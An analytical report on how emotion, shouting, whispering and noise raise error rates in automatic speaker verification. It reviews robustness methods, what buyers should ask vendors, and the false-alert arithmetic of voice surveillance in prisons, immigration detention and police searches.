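The IEMOCAP figures are very weak evidence of how much emotional speech raises error rates. Guessing would give an EER of 50%, and the system was already close to that on neutral speech, so it had little room to get worse. Pappagari and colleagues attribute the poor performance to short clips, most of them under four seconds, and to recordings unlike the network's training data.

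Emotional speech is not always harder than neutral speech when the emotions in the two recordings match. It was harder in MSP-Podcast, as in RAVDESS, but in CREMA-D neutral pairs were the hardest of the matched pairs and sad pairs the easiest. One possible reason sad pairs were easiest is that an actor who has settled on a way of performing sadness repeats it closely from one sentence to the next.

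The effect of mismatched emotions also differs between CREMA-D and MSP-Podcast. In CREMA-D, every mixed pair had a higher EER than every matched pair. In MSP-Podcast, comparing neutral with angry speech (13.0%) was no worse than comparing two angry recordings (13.1%), and pairing neutral speech with happy or sad speech gave a lower EER than pairing two happy or two sad recordings. The increase in errors there seems to come mostly from the emotional recording itself, at least when the other one is neutral. If this were true of natural speech in general, an examiner would gain little by finding a known recording in which the suspect is also angry. One collection of podcasts is not enough to establish that, especially as results from the acted collections suggest the opposite.

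### Shouting, whispering and altered voices

Vocal effort is easier to test than emotion because people can shout or whisper on request. Kamel and colleagues ran their twelve networks on EARS, a collection of echo-free recordings that includes real shouting and whispering. Baali, Bisht and colleagues (2025) tested Lombard speech (voices raised over noise) in *SVeritas*, a broad benchmark, using 54 speakers and sentences of a fixed structure. *SVeritas* lists emotional state among the conditions in its scope but gives no error rates for it.

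The first two rows of this table show the results for EARS and the other two those for Lombard speech:

| Altered voice and system | Both normal | Both altered | One normal, one altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shouted, average of twelve networks | 14.8% | 14.8% | 16.2–17.1% |
| Whispered, average of twelve networks | 14.8% | 15.7% | 20.9% |
| Lombard, ECAPA-TDNN, men | 0.56% | 0.57% | 1.68% |
| Lombard, ECAPA-TDNN, women | 1.05% | 0.99% | 2.50% |

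In three of the four rows, speakers were about as easy to identify from matched altered speech as from matched normal speech, and only a mismatch noticeably raised error rates. Whispered speech was slightly harder even when matched. This pattern is clearer than the one for emotion.

Shouting raises the error rate by a surprisingly small amount, about two points. The twelve-network average again includes the weak general models, which may hide a larger proportional rise in the good ones. People who shout because a researcher asked them to may also hold back, and a real shout into a phone can overload the microphone, adding distortion that a careful studio recording doesn't have. The small rise is therefore not good evidence that shouted threats are nearly as easy to compare as calm speech.

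Mixing normal and Lombard speech at least doubled ECAPA-TDNN's EER, although the EER stayed low. The test probably makes the rise look larger than it would be in a case, because the same-speaker pairs combined one normal and one Lombard recording, but the different-speaker pairs always used two recordings of the same kind. Two strangers should sound more alike when both speak normally than when one raises his voice, so false matches were more likely in the test than they would be when comparing a raised voice with a normal one.

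Whispering raises error rates more than shouting does. In *Enhancing Speaker Verification with Whispered Speech via Post-Processing*, the hardest comparison was also between normal and whispered speech. A frightened caller who whispers may therefore be harder to identify than one who shouts.

The most controlled test of altered voices is *Automatic speaker recognition with variation across vocal conditions*, a York study by Hughes, Wormald and colleagues (2023). Six male phoneticians read the same passage in 17 different ways, three times in each of three sessions held at least a week apart. Phoneticians can change one feature of the voice while holding the others fairly steady, which nobody can do with real anger. A forensic program called VOCALISE compared recordings from different sessions. The researchers then converted its scores into likelihood ratios, a step called calibration, using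 recordings of 20 other speakers in their normal voices.

They measured the result by the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which shows how misleading a set of likelihood ratios is. A perfect system scores 0. One that always answers 1, and so never favours either side, scores 1, and anything above that is worse than no system at all. When both recordings were in the same kind of voice, the program did very well on everything except whispering. When one recording was in the speaker's normal voice, the results were as follows:

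| Cllr | Voice in the other recording |
|---|---|
| Above 2 | Whisper |
| Above 1 | High pitch, lowered larynx |
| 0.5 to 1 | Pen between the teeth, pinched nose, tongue pulled back, tongue curled back |
| Below 0.5 | Fast, lively, monotone, low pitch, breathy, creaky, put-on accents and the rest |

The program performed worse mainly because its scores dropped overall. It could still separate the six men fairly well, but scores for pairs of recordings from the same man moved towards "different speakers", which was wrong. Scores for pairs from different men moved even further in that direction, which was correct for them. A drop like this mostly makes the program miss true matches rather than produce false ones.

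An EER doesn't show such a drop, and Kamel and colleagues warn that their figures don't measure the risk at a fixed threshold. If fear lowers scores the way these altered voices did, a police unit that set its threshold on calm speech could miss far more than 25.6% of frightened speakers, while its false matches stayed rare. That would make suspects harder to find. It could also mislead a court if the defence used a low score to argue that the caller was somebody else.

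The York results on high pitch may explain why some emotional voices are harder to recognise than others. The man who raised his pitch the most had the worst Cllr, but he had also raised his larynx, which shortens the vocal tract and changes the whole spectrum. Among the other five speakers, the rise in pitch had no clear link to Cllr. Hughes and colleagues suggest that faster vibration of the vocal folds may do little harm on its own. If so, an examiner should worry less about how high a frightened voice is than about whether it sounds strained or changed throughout. This is only a reasonable guess, because the study had six speakers and none of its 17 conditions was an emotion, although York researchers have separately tested a forensic system on angry and fearful speech.

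### Short clips, noise and small groups of speakers

Emotional recordings often have other problems that cause errors, and a careless tester can wrongly attribute those errors to emotion. The most obvious problem is short clips. In tests by Shangguan and colleagues, the average EER of 18 systems on VoxCeleb speech was 31.2% with half-second clips and 4.7% with three-second clips. On the Chinese CN-Celeb recordings, it fell from 36.1% to 15.6%. Both differences are larger than the 17-point effect of fear in RAVDESS. Having everyone say the same sentence reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because an agitated speaker may hurry and produce a shorter clip.

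Background noise can raise error rates as much as emotion does. Baali and colleagues added noise to recordings from Common Voice, a collection of speech from volunteers. ECAPA-TDNN's EER rose from 6.1% on the original recordings to 13.6% with environmental noise 15 decibels quieter than the speech, and to 26.0% with other people's voices at the same level. Background voices therefore reduced this one good network's accuracy about as much as acted fear reduced the average accuracy of the twelve networks.

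Emotional speech and background noise may occur together in a real call. When Kamel and colleagues added background voices only 5 decibels quieter than the speaker, the average EER was 34.3% for neutral speech and 40.1% for fearful speech. To test whether the two effects add up, they added the error for emotional speech without noise to the error for neutral speech with noise, then subtracted the error for clean neutral speech, which would otherwise count twice. Across all emotions and types of noise, the speaker-trained networks' error was only 0.9 percentage points higher than this sum, but for fearful speech with loud background voices it was 9 points higher. An examiner who measures the two effects separately could therefore underestimate the error for a frightened caller with other people talking in the background.

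People who are arguing also talk over each other. Shangguan and colleagues report that the average EER rose from 4.8% with light overlap to 17.6% with heavy overlap in one set of meeting recordings, and from 14.8% to 30.0% in another collection. In the same benchmark, the 18 systems had an average EER of under 15.5% on a group combining emotional, whispered and Lombard speech. They did worse with different microphones and devices, and much worse with accents and changes of genre. The emotional speech comes from the very clean ESD collection, so it is probably easier than an angry phone call. Still, an error on an angry recording may have a cause other than the anger.

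The number of speakers also matters, though it is easy to overlook when there are many comparisons. *Improved Vocal Effort Transfer Vector Estimation for Vocal Effort-Robust Speaker Verification* (2023) describes a test of normal and shouted Finnish with 557,040 comparisons from 22 speakers. If every speaker appears equally often, one man with an unusual shout is in one in eleven of the different-speaker pairs. In a test with six speakers, like the one in York, he would be in one in three. More comparisons of the same few people make the error rate more precise for them, but don't show how far it applies to anyone else.

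### Acted and natural emotion

Most of these figures come from actors' speech. If the actors exaggerate, the tests overstate how much emotion raises error rates. But a person who is really afraid may lose control of their voice in ways an actor wouldn't reproduce, in which case the tests understate the effect.

Pappagari and colleagues ran one network on both acted and natural speech. Pairing neutral speech with angry speech, rather than with more neutral speech, raised the EER by about 5 points in each acted collection and by 4 points in the podcasts. The proportional increase was much larger in the podcasts, at 45% against 20% in CREMA-D and 13% in IEMOCAP, because the EER there started so much lower. The collections also differ in their sentences, clip lengths and recording conditions. The results don't show that actors consistently overstate the effect, and they certainly don't show that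 it disappears in natural speech.

Natural speech may also differ from the speech in a criminal case. The emotion labels in MSP-Podcast come from listeners' votes, so "angry" means a clip sounded angry to them. People on podcasts know that strangers will hear them, and their anger may often be only irritation. The collectors also removed noisy, overlapping and telephone-quality speech, which would exclude a large share of police recordings. For a violent threat or a call for help, a 45% rise in the EER is probably an underestimate.

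A harsher test of the same podcast collection produced much higher error rates. Sandler and Ross (2023), in *Vocal Style Factorization for Effective Speaker Recognition in Affective Scenarios*, cut the recordings into pieces of at most two seconds and compared them using a standard ECAPA-TDNN trained on VoxCeleb. The model's EER was between 29% and 34% on three sets of recordings. At a threshold that limited false matches to 1%, it recognised only 12–15% of same-speaker pairs.

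Emotion can't explain all of that, because the test sets also include neutral speech and the clips are very short. But length alone doesn't explain it either, since Yin and colleagues' ECAPA-TDNN had an EER of only 2.9% on two-second clips of celebrity speech. The rest could come from emotion, the change of material or the way Sandler and Ross set up the test. Separating these causes would require calm and emotional recordings of the same people, of equal length and made over the same kind of line.

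## How systems can be made less sensitive to emotion

Developers have tried to reduce errors on emotional speech by changing the stored voice sample, the network's training, the scoring and the embedding. Most of the tests predate 2025, and many used recognisers that are now outdated. The tests also relied mainly on actors and small groups of speakers. Their results are a reasonable basis for choosing which methods to try, but a poor predictor of the error rate a buyer would get.

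### Enrolling a person with several speaking styles

Enrolling someone means storing a sample of their voice for later comparisons. The sample is usually calm speech, but a developer can also ask for loud, hurried or angry speech, make an embedding of each style and average the embeddings. The average should be closer to the person's agitated speech than an embedding of calm speech alone.

Rusko, Trnka and colleagues, in *Weaknesses of Voice Biometrics*, tested this in 2018 with 22 Slovak speakers. The speakers acted six levels of agitation, from comforting scared children to warning people whose lives were in danger. The recogniser used the older i-vector method. These are the EERs for four of the stored samples:

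| Stored sample | Neutral speech | Commands | Extreme warnings | Average of all six levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral only | 5.2% | 10.5% | 22.5% | 11.2% |
| Extreme only | 21.9% | 14.0% | 8.8% | 17.9% |
| Neutral, commands and extreme | 9.2% | 5.3% | 12.2% | 11.0% |
| All six levels | 12.5% | 12.0% | 12.2% | 10.2% |

Storing all six levels nearly halved the error on extreme warnings but more than doubled it on neutral speech, and the average fell by only one point. Most monitored calls are presumably fairly calm, so a prison that enrolled everyone this way could end up with more errors overall. The benefit also may not extend to styles missing from the sample. A sample of commands alone was hardly better than a neutral one for recognising extreme warnings (22.0% error against 22.5%).

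In *Emotion Invariant Speaker Embeddings for Speaker Identification with Emotional Speech*, Sarma and Das (2020) found that averaging did not reduce accuracy on neutral speech. Their i-vector system identified speakers among the ten actors in IEMOCAP, using 30-second recordings. It was right 81.7% of the time with neutral samples and 87.9% with samples averaged over neutral, happy, angry and sad speech. On angry speech, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 85.2%. However, picking one of ten known people is much easier than most police searches.

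It is unclear whether a sample in the matching emotion helps systems that use neural embeddings. Kamel and colleagues found an advantage for acted fear, but Pappagari and colleagues found none for anger in podcasts. Even if it does help, police can't ask a suspect for a sample of real fear, although they may already have a recording of him in an argument.

### Training on emotional or converted speech

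A developer can instead train the network on more emotional speech, so that it learns to place one person's calm and angry clips close together. But enough emotional speech is hard to find. In the everyday recordings used for training in *Improving speaker verification robustness with synthetic emotional utterances* (Koditala, Ju and colleagues, 2024), 90% of utterances were neutral and only 0.6% were angry.

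Researchers made artificial emotional speech to train a speaker recogniser. One converter learned from acted recordings to turn neutral sentences into angry ones, and another to turn them into happy ones. A separate network learned to distinguish the converted speech from real emotional speech, while the converter learned to produce speech that this network would classify as real. Another network converted each sentence back to neutral, and training penalised any difference from the original. This penalty should preserve the words and the speaker's voice. The researchers then added the converted sentences to the recogniser's training data, labelled with the original speakers' names.

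On 204 speakers who were not in the training data, the equal error rate for emotional speech fell by only between 1.08% and 3.64% of its previous value, so a rate of 10% would fall to 9.64% at best. The two larger amounts of converted speech also made neutral speech slightly harder to recognise.

There is also little sign that the benefit extends to other emotions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers tried nine mixtures of neutral and converted speech, and all nine raised error rates on sad speech, which they had not converted. Results on angry speech ranged from 8% worse to 22% better, but much of that range may be chance, as there were only 494 angry test recordings. The recogniser was also deliberately small, and a larger network might learn more from the same material.

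Training on synthetic whispers looks more promising. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with Whispered Speech via Post-Processing* describes an earlier system whose developers trained it this way and adjusted its scores when it detected whispering. Its performance in comparing normal with whispered speech improved by 46%. Whispering may be easier to imitate because it changes every voice in much the same way, by removing the vibration of the vocal folds.

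### Recognising the emotion first

Another approach is to identify the emotion in a recording and then use a model of how the speaker sounds when expressing it. *Employing Emotion Cues to Verify Speakers in Emotional Talking Environments* (2017) describes a system that first chose the most probable of six emotions, then compared the recording with the claimed speaker's model for that emotion.

The average EER fell from 14.75% to 7.75% on 40 untrained American speakers, and from 14.58% to 8.17% on eight actors. For the 40 speakers, it fell from 18.5% to 8.5% with fear and from 18.5% to 10.5% with anger. These are the largest gains of any method for emotional speech, but every speaker had to supply all six emotions in advance. The first stage also learned the emotions from the same people whose speech it later classified, and it identified the emotion correctly about 92% of the time. When the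 researcher deliberately gave the second stage the wrong emotion, the EER rose again to about 15%.

The study's scoring formula is also odd, because it checks whether a recording fits the recognised emotion better than the other five emotions. Verification systems normally check whether a recording fits the claimed speaker better than it fits other people. The lower error rates may therefore be weaker evidence of improved speaker recognition than they appear.

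In *Three-Stage Speaker Verification Architecture in Emotional Talking Environments*, Shahin and Nassif (2018) added a step that identifies the speaker's sex before the emotion, and reported a further improvement. The extra step can also introduce errors, since even human listeners sometimes mistake a sobbing man for a woman.

A lighter method keeps a single model of each speaker and adjusts the score for the emotion. In its usual form the calculation is

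adjusted score = (score − μ_e) / σ_e,

where μ_e and σ_e are the mean and standard deviation of the scores that strangers get in emotion e. Suppose strangers average 0.20 when calm and 0.05 when angry, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both cases. A score of 0.35 is then 1.5 standard deviations above the average for calm speech but 3 above it for angry speech. Shahin and Nassif cite an average performance of 88.5% for a 2006 version of this method, but give no figure for the same system without the adjustment.

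This adjustment treats all angry comparisons alike, so it can't change their order, and the EER for angry speech alone stays the same. It can only make the scores fit a threshold chosen for calm speech. That would still be useful if emotion generally lowers scores, as altered voices did in the York study.

In *Cost-Sensitive Learning for Emotion Robust Speaker Recognition*, Li, Yang and Dai (2014) described a system that needed only neutral samples. It measured the average pitch of each voiced stretch of speech and gave more weight to stretches below a limit, which was different for men and women. They reported an 8% improvement in the identification rate on acted Mandarin speech from 50 people. Modern networks already learn such weights, and the York results suggest that high pitch may not be the main problem.

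### Separating emotion from identity in the embedding

Several researchers have tried to remove the traces of emotion from embeddings without retraining the whole recogniser. Lin and colleagues did this in 2025 with an extra network called DTG-VAE. It turns each embedding into two lists of 256 numbers, one trained to predict the speaker and the other to predict the emotion. A penalty limits the information the lists share, and another part of the network is trained to rebuild the original embedding from both, so that nothing important gets lost. The system then keeps only the speaker list.

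The test was to group IEMOCAP recordings by speaker. These are the adjusted Rand indices with the k-means algorithm, where 1 is perfect:

| Embedding | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | DTG-VAE | DTG-VAE without emotion labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-vector | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| r-vector | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The improvement over the original embeddings is large, but the last column shows that the method did about as well without the training signal for emotion. Without the signal for speakers, the index dropped to 0.02, 0.66 and 0.46. Emotion labels made each speaker's group more compact, but most of the gain seems to come from learning to recognise these ten people. The researchers split the recordings at random, so the same people appeared in training and testing. The test therefore doesn't show whether the method works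 on new speakers, as police would usually need it to, or on new emotions.

A 2020 study by Sarma and Das had the same problem, because its network had learned from the same ten speakers. They trained the small network to turn a person's emotional i-vector into that person's neutral one. This raised accuracy from 87.9% with averaged samples to 90.5%, but accuracy on neutral speech fell from 93.8% to 92.5%.

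*Maestro-EVC* (2025) uses an adversarial method to make emotion harder to detect. Its developers added new layers to an already trained ECAPA-TDNN network and attached a classifier that predicts emotion, then reversed the classifier's training signal before it reached the new layers. They also trained those layers to place recordings of one speaker in different emotions closer together than recordings of different speakers. The system is designed to change the emotion in a recorded voice, so success at that wouldn't show that it identifies speakers more accurately.

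### Correcting embeddings of shouted speech

Shouting is a better candidate for correction than anger because it changes people's voices more similarly. In *Vocal effort compensation for MFCC feature extraction* (2019), Jokinen, Saeidi and colleagues altered the spectrum of shouts to resemble normal speech before extracting features. They reported considerable improvements with an i-vector system. Later methods correct the embedding instead.

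*Improved Vocal Effort Transfer Vector Estimation for Vocal Effort-Robust Speaker Verification*, from 2023, treats a shouted embedding y as the speaker's normal embedding x plus a shift v:

y = x + v.

If the system can estimate v, the shift that shouting causes in the embedding, it can subtract that shift. It learns to estimate v from pairs of recordings in which someone says the same sentence once normally and once shouting. For a new shout, the system first compresses the 256-number embedding, y, to 16 numbers, because there are too few shouted recordings to fit a larger model. It then compares the result with eight patterns learned from the pairs. Each pattern gives an estimate of the shift, and the system averages the eight, giving more weight to the patterns that fit better. Finally, it expands this average to 256 numbers and subtracts it from y.

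The first row of this table shows an older correction by Prieto, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Shouted Speech Compensation for Speaker Verification Robust to Vocal Effort Conditions*, and the other two show the 2023 method. The figures are EERs before and after correction:

| Voices and recogniser | Both normal | Both altered | One normal, one altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shouted Finnish, x-vector | 12.9% | 16.4% → 14.0% | 27.7% → 26.4% |
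| Shouted Finnish, WavLM with ECAPA-TDNN | 7.3% | 9.9% → 5.9% | 21.8% → 17.7% |
| Whispered English, WavLM with ECAPA-TDNN | 0.6% | 5.3% → 2.9% | 9.8% → 8.9% |

The 2023 method cut the error rate by about four percentage points when comparing a normal voice with a shout, the comparison that matters most in casework. The remaining error rate is still more than double the rate for two normal recordings. The gain held for new speakers when the researchers tested each person after training on only the other 21. However, all 22 were Finnish speakers who had recorded the same 24 sentences in the same echo-free room. The researchers trained separate corrections for shouting and whispering, and didn't test either in another language or on emotional speech.

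A correction can also increase errors. When the 2023 researchers estimated the normal embedding directly, without first estimating the shift, the EER for normal against shouted speech rose from 21.8% to 35.6%. The estimated embedding had lost much of the information that identified the speaker. The type of correction that had worked best for Prieto and colleagues raised the EER for normal against whispered speech from 9.8% to 11.5%.

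The system also needs information about when to apply the correction, which it was given in the 2023 test. Prieto and colleagues used an automatic detector that was right 98% of the time but only had to separate clear shouts from normal speech. Omidi and Hansen (2026), in *Advancing Speaker-Based Vocal Effort Classification with WavLM and Data Augmentation*, set the harder task of distinguishing four levels, from soft to very loud, without using volume as a clue. Their best system was right 78.2% of the time on laboratory recordings of 50 English speakers, and it mostly confused neighbouring levels. Correction is therefore hardest for a caller who raises his voice without quite shouting.

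### Flagging unreliable comparisons

A buyer can also leave the recogniser unchanged and use an emotion detector to warn that a result may be unreliable. Parthasarathy and Busso (2017), in *Predicting Speaker Recognition Reliability by Considering Emotional Content*, tested this on natural podcast speech from 80 people. At least five listeners had rated each sentence for arousal, from very passive to very active, and for valence, from very negative to very positive. The researchers calculated the recogniser's EER for different combinations of these ratings. They classed combinations with an EER below 2% as reliable, those above 3% as unreliable, and those in between as uncertain. A second network then predicted the class from the sound alone.

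The detector was not very good at identifying unreliable sentences. Of the 1,158 sentences in the unreliable zone, it flagged 417, called 540 uncertain and passed 201 as reliable. More than half of the 979 sentences it flagged belonged in another zone. The warnings still had some value, since unreliable sentences made up 20% of the whole set but only 10% of those the detector passed.

Another problem is that the researchers drew the zones using the same sentences on which they later tested the detector. A different recogniser would also need different zones. Even in the unreliable zone the EER was only 2.85%, so most flagged comparisons would have been correct anyway. The rate may have been this low because the system had about 150 seconds of each person's speech to learn from. A threatening call could be far more extreme than anything in the podcasts, and the zones offer little guidance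 for such calls.

Flagging a recording as emotional adds an uncertain claim about how the speaker feels to the uncertain claim about who they are. An officer who sees "highly agitated" next to a name may treat it as a sign of guilt or danger, although the detector was only meant to assess the quality of a comparison. Warnings based on noise, length or obvious shouting avoid most of this risk. Parthasarathy and Busso cite a system that used background noise, among other things, to identify unreliable recordings. Discarding those recordings reduced its EER from 9.3% to 2.8%. The system would not flag a clear recording of a frightened person, but an examiner who listens to the call could often hear the fear.

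### What to ask a vendor

A vendor should be able to show error rates for the exact version on sale, with any correction for emotion switched on and off. The test should use calm and agitated recordings of the same people, none of whom appear in the training data, in the buyer's language and over a similar phone line. It should include an emotion that the developer left out of training, and the system should have to detect emotion or shouting itself. The buyer also needs the results for calm speech, because several of these methods made those results worse.

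The vendor should report misses and false matches at the recommended threshold, not just an EER. If the product rejects or flags difficult recordings, the vendor should also report how many it rejects or flags.

Some companies publish research on these problems. Amazon employees worked on the study of converted speech, and the 2020 shouting study's first author worked at VeriDas, a Spanish company. But the first study tested a small recogniser on everyday speech, the second tested a freely available x-vector system, and neither gives an error rate for a product sold to police or prisons. A buyer should ask vendors of such products for results on emotional speech rather than accept an accuracy figure from calm recordings.

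## Searching monitored calls for a speaker

A monitoring system compares the voices on thousands of calls with stored voice profiles and alerts staff when a similarity score crosses a threshold. It may search all calls for one wanted person, or check that each caller is the person whose account they are using. In a search, very few of the calls involve the wanted person, so a system that rarely makes a false match can still produce more false alerts than true ones.

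### From enrolment to alert

The European research project SIIP (Speaker Identification Integrated Project) built a search system for police between 2014 and 2018. Its *Final Report Summary*, published on the EU's research website CORDIS, gives one of the fuller public descriptions of the process, in three steps. First, operators collect intercepted recordings and calibrate the system for each source and dialect. They then enrol suspects by cleaning up good-quality voice samples and storing the resulting profiles in a reference database. Finally, the software looks for a match between an intercepted voice and the stored profiles.

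A prison can build a profile of a prisoner's voice without asking him for a sample. It already holds hours of recorded calls, which each prisoner makes with a personal identification number (PIN), and software can average the embeddings from those calls into a profile. But the PIN may be the only evidence of who was talking. If two men have shared a PIN for months, the profile may mix both voices or belong entirely to the wrong man. Someone should therefore check a few of the calls used to build the profile by other means, for example against a recorded interview.

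Every call also has at least two voices, and software has to separate them unless the phone system records each end on its own channel. Heated calls are probably the hardest to separate because people talk over each other.

The system then computes an embedding for each voice, scores it against the profiles and ranks the candidates. Some candidate always ranks first, even when the speaker isn't in the database, so a high rank justifies an alert only if the score is also above the threshold.

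SIIP combined the voice score with estimates of the speaker's sex, age, language and accent, and with a keyword search. CORDIS reports that the combination identified people much better than any of these tools alone. Combining them could also cause new errors on emotional speech, for example if the software mistook a sobbing man for a woman and lowered his score.

### Prison calls in the United States

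LEO Technologies (LeoTech), a Texas company, launched Verus Voice AI, a product for prison calls, on 27 July 2026. According to Biometric Update's *LEO Technologies extends prison surveillance from calls to voices, faces, and behavior*, the product continuously builds voice identities from monitored calls and alerts investigators when a speaker doesn't seem to match the owner of the PIN used for the call.

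Correctional News' *LEO Technologies Launches Verus Voice AI Tool to Detect PIN Abuse* (2026), an article based on the press release, says alerts go to investigators and facility staff, who can compare them with the prisoner's history on LEO's wider platform. The company promises that qualified staff will evaluate each finding before anyone acts on it. The article doesn't say what makes them qualified, or whether they have to listen to the call.

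LeoTech's website advertises much more than PIN checks. Stan (2026), in *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers*, quotes its invitation to "upload any voice sample and instantly search for matches across all conversations". The company also offers to identify voices across agencies, "even when they don't want to be identified". Staff could still review the search results, but a search across all conversations involves far more comparisons than a PIN check, and so far more chances of a false match.

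Tim Anderson, a senior vice president at LEO, argues in the press release that prisoners' PINs and phones can be shared or swapped, "but a voice can't be". That is a fair argument for checking voices as well as PINs, but it doesn't show how often the software gets a voice wrong. Neither Correctional News nor Biometric Update gives an error rate for the product on calm or angry speech.

Speed may also affect accuracy. LeoTech promises to detect PIN abuse "as it happens", but an alert in the first seconds of a call relies on much less speech than a check of the whole recording. The company says its platform has processed over a billion calls and transcribed 4.2 billion minutes, an average of about four minutes a call if both figures cover the same calls. A prison that can wait for the call to end should get fewer errors.

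It is not clear how many prisons use the product. A five-year, $106 million contract between LEO and the Federal Bureau of Prisons was reported in May 2026, before the launch. Correctional News lists the contract's purposes as transcription, translation, search and analysis and doesn't mention voice identification, so the contract isn't evidence that federal prisons identify callers by voice. Four days after the launch, LEO Technologies (2026) announced another product, Verus ION, that links voice results with video and other records. With these records linked, a false voice match could affect how staff read a prisoner's other records if they don't correct it quickly.

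Voice profiles in US prisons predate this product. Stare Into The Lights My Pretties' *Prisons Across the United States Are Quietly Building Databases*, a repost of an earlier investigation, reports that prison authorities had enrolled the voices of hundreds of thousands of prisoners. New York's system also analysed the voices of people outside prison to find those who regularly spoke to several prisoners. TurnKey Corrections, another supplier, advertises voice biometrics for jail calls and visits.

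### The ICE request

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is considering something similar for immigration detention. Kimery (2026) reported on 13 October, in *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers*, that the agency wants to combine voice biometrics with video analysis and detention records to identify speakers and reconstruct what detainees did.

*ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* (Manríquez, 2026) describes 133 answers that ICE posted for potential suppliers on 27 October. ICE confirmed that suppliers had until 29 October to respond. The voice profiles would come from millions of calls already in ICE's archives and would include people outside detention who answered the phone. ICE had not yet decided how long to keep the profiles.

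This was a request for information, which an agency uses to find out what suppliers can offer before it decides what to buy. It shows what ICE is interested in, but not that ICE has bought or used such a system.

Voice profiles of the people detainees call would be less reliable than profiles of detainees. A detainee's identity is on record, and ICE could compare an archived call with a recorded interview. ICE may have only a phone number for the person who answers, and a whole family might share that number. The software could still show that the same voice appears in several calls, but ICE would need other evidence to identify the speaker. If the only archived call with a mother is one in which she has just learned of her son's detention, her profile will also reflect how she sounds when upset.

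*US Plan Requires Biometrics From All Immigration Benefit Seekers* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports on a proposed rule that could give ICE's parent department another source of voice samples. Every applicant for an immigration benefit would have to provide biometrics, which could include voice prints, and the rule would also allow collection during removal proceedings. The samples would have names attached, but the speakers would presumably be calm, so comparing the samples with distressed calls would create an emotion mismatch.

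### Police searches outside the United States

SIIP, a speaker identification system, is a well-documented example from outside the United States. Interpol and police forces from Italy, Britain, Portugal and Germany helped to design and test it. Interpol's *Speaker Identification Integrated Project (SIIP)* lists social media and lawfully intercepted phone calls among the system's sources. At the final field test, described in Idiap's *SIIP* (2017), London's Metropolitan Police and Portugal's Polícia Judiciária demonstrated the system on real recordings in different languages. According to CORDIS, participants also used the test to solve real cases.

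The police had reason to want such a system because suspects switch between prepaid phones or borrow one from a passer-by, so a phone number is weak evidence of who is talking. CORDIS cites an estimate that 30% of transcripts from lawful interception involve an unknown person at the other end. The project also aimed to filter out innocent people who use a suspect's phone, such as family members. A false match could then lead the system to discard a suspect's call because it mistook him for his brother.

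There is good evidence that several European police forces tested SIIP, but the project's records don't show that police use it now. The Intercept (2018) described a 10-million-euro Interpol system that would compare unknown voices with a global database. According to the CORDIS report, however, Interpol would need a mandate before countries could exchange data through it, and wide adoption of the full system was unlikely in the short term.

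### How many alerts are right

The usefulness of an alert depends on how rare the target's calls are, as well as on the system's error rates. Suppose N calls include T calls by the target, and the system has a miss rate m and a false-match rate f. Then

share of alerts that are right = T(1 − m) / [T(1 − m) + (N − T)f].

The numbers in this example are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any search. A prison system records 50,000 calls a day, and 5 of them are the target's. If the speaker identification software wrongly flags 0.1% of other people's calls and misses 5% of the target's, it produces about 50 false alerts and an average of 4.75 true ones a day, so only about 9% of its alerts are correct.

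Now suppose that a tenth of all calls are heated, that heated calls have a false-match rate of 0.5%, and that the system misses 40% of the target's angry calls. There are then 45 false alerts from ordinary calls and 25 from heated ones. The number of true alerts depends on how often the target is angry:

| Situation | False alerts | True alerts | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls calm | 50 | 4.75 | 9% |
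| A tenth of calls heated, target angry in a tenth of his | 70 | 4.6 | 6% |
| A tenth of calls heated, target angry in all of his | 70 | 3 | 4% |

Most of the problem exists even when the speaker is calm. In the calm case, for half of the alerts to be correct, the false-match rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 with no increase in misses. A stricter threshold would cause the system to miss more of the target's calls, and angry calls would probably be among the first missed.

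Searching for more people multiplies the false alerts. Checking the same 50,000 calls against 1,000 profiles instead of one requires 50 million comparisons. At a false-match rate of 0.1%, that gives 50,000 false matches a day, or one per call on average. SIIP's designers had an even larger search in mind, comparing about a million social media files with 1,000 profiles. That makes a billion comparisons, so even a false-match rate of one in a million would give 1,000 false matches.

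Published tests are discouraging about rare targets, though none used prison calls. Kamel and colleagues calculated a detection cost for their twelve networks on acted emotional speech. They assumed that 1% of comparisons involve the same speaker, which is 100 times the proportion of target calls in the prison example. A system that never reports a match has a detection cost of 1. The networks averaged 0.617, even with the best threshold for each condition. This is only 38% lower than having no system, although the average includes some networks that were not trained to recognise speakers.

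Sandler and Ross found that a standard network had a recognition rate of 12–15% on podcast clips when false matches were limited to 1%. At that rate, the prison in the example would get 500 false alerts a day and less than one true one. Their own network, trained on podcast speech, raised the rate from 27.6% for a baseline to 46.2% in one comparison. It would still find only two or three of the target's five calls, and the prison would still get 500 false alerts a day. Results should be better on whole phone calls, because the podcast clips lasted at most two seconds.

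In a PIN check, the two errors have the opposite effect because the system raises an alert when the voice does not match. A miss therefore becomes a false alert against someone who used their own PIN. Suppose that 500 of the 50,000 callers use somebody else's PIN. With 5% misses, the system would wrongly flag 2,475 of the other 49,500. If a tenth of those 49,500 were angry and the system missed 40% of them, it would wrongly flag about 4,200 in total. A prison would presumably set a lower threshold for PIN checks and let more borrowed PINs through. Even so, upset prisoners would face more suspicion of breaking the rules than calm ones.

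### How emotion affects the two errors

A simple model shows how one change in the voice can cause both misses and false matches. As in the correction for shouted speech, suppose that shouting adds a shift v to a person's normal embedding. Assume that the normal embeddings of two strangers have length 1 and a cosine score of 0, that v is the same for everyone, and that it is unrelated to either voice. If the shift has length k, then

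one person, calm and shouting: score = 1 / √(1 + k²)

two strangers, both shouting: score = k² / (1 + k²).

These are the resulting scores:

| Pair | No shift | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, one calm and one shouting | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Same person, both shouting | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strangers, one calm and one shouting | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Strangers, both shouting | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

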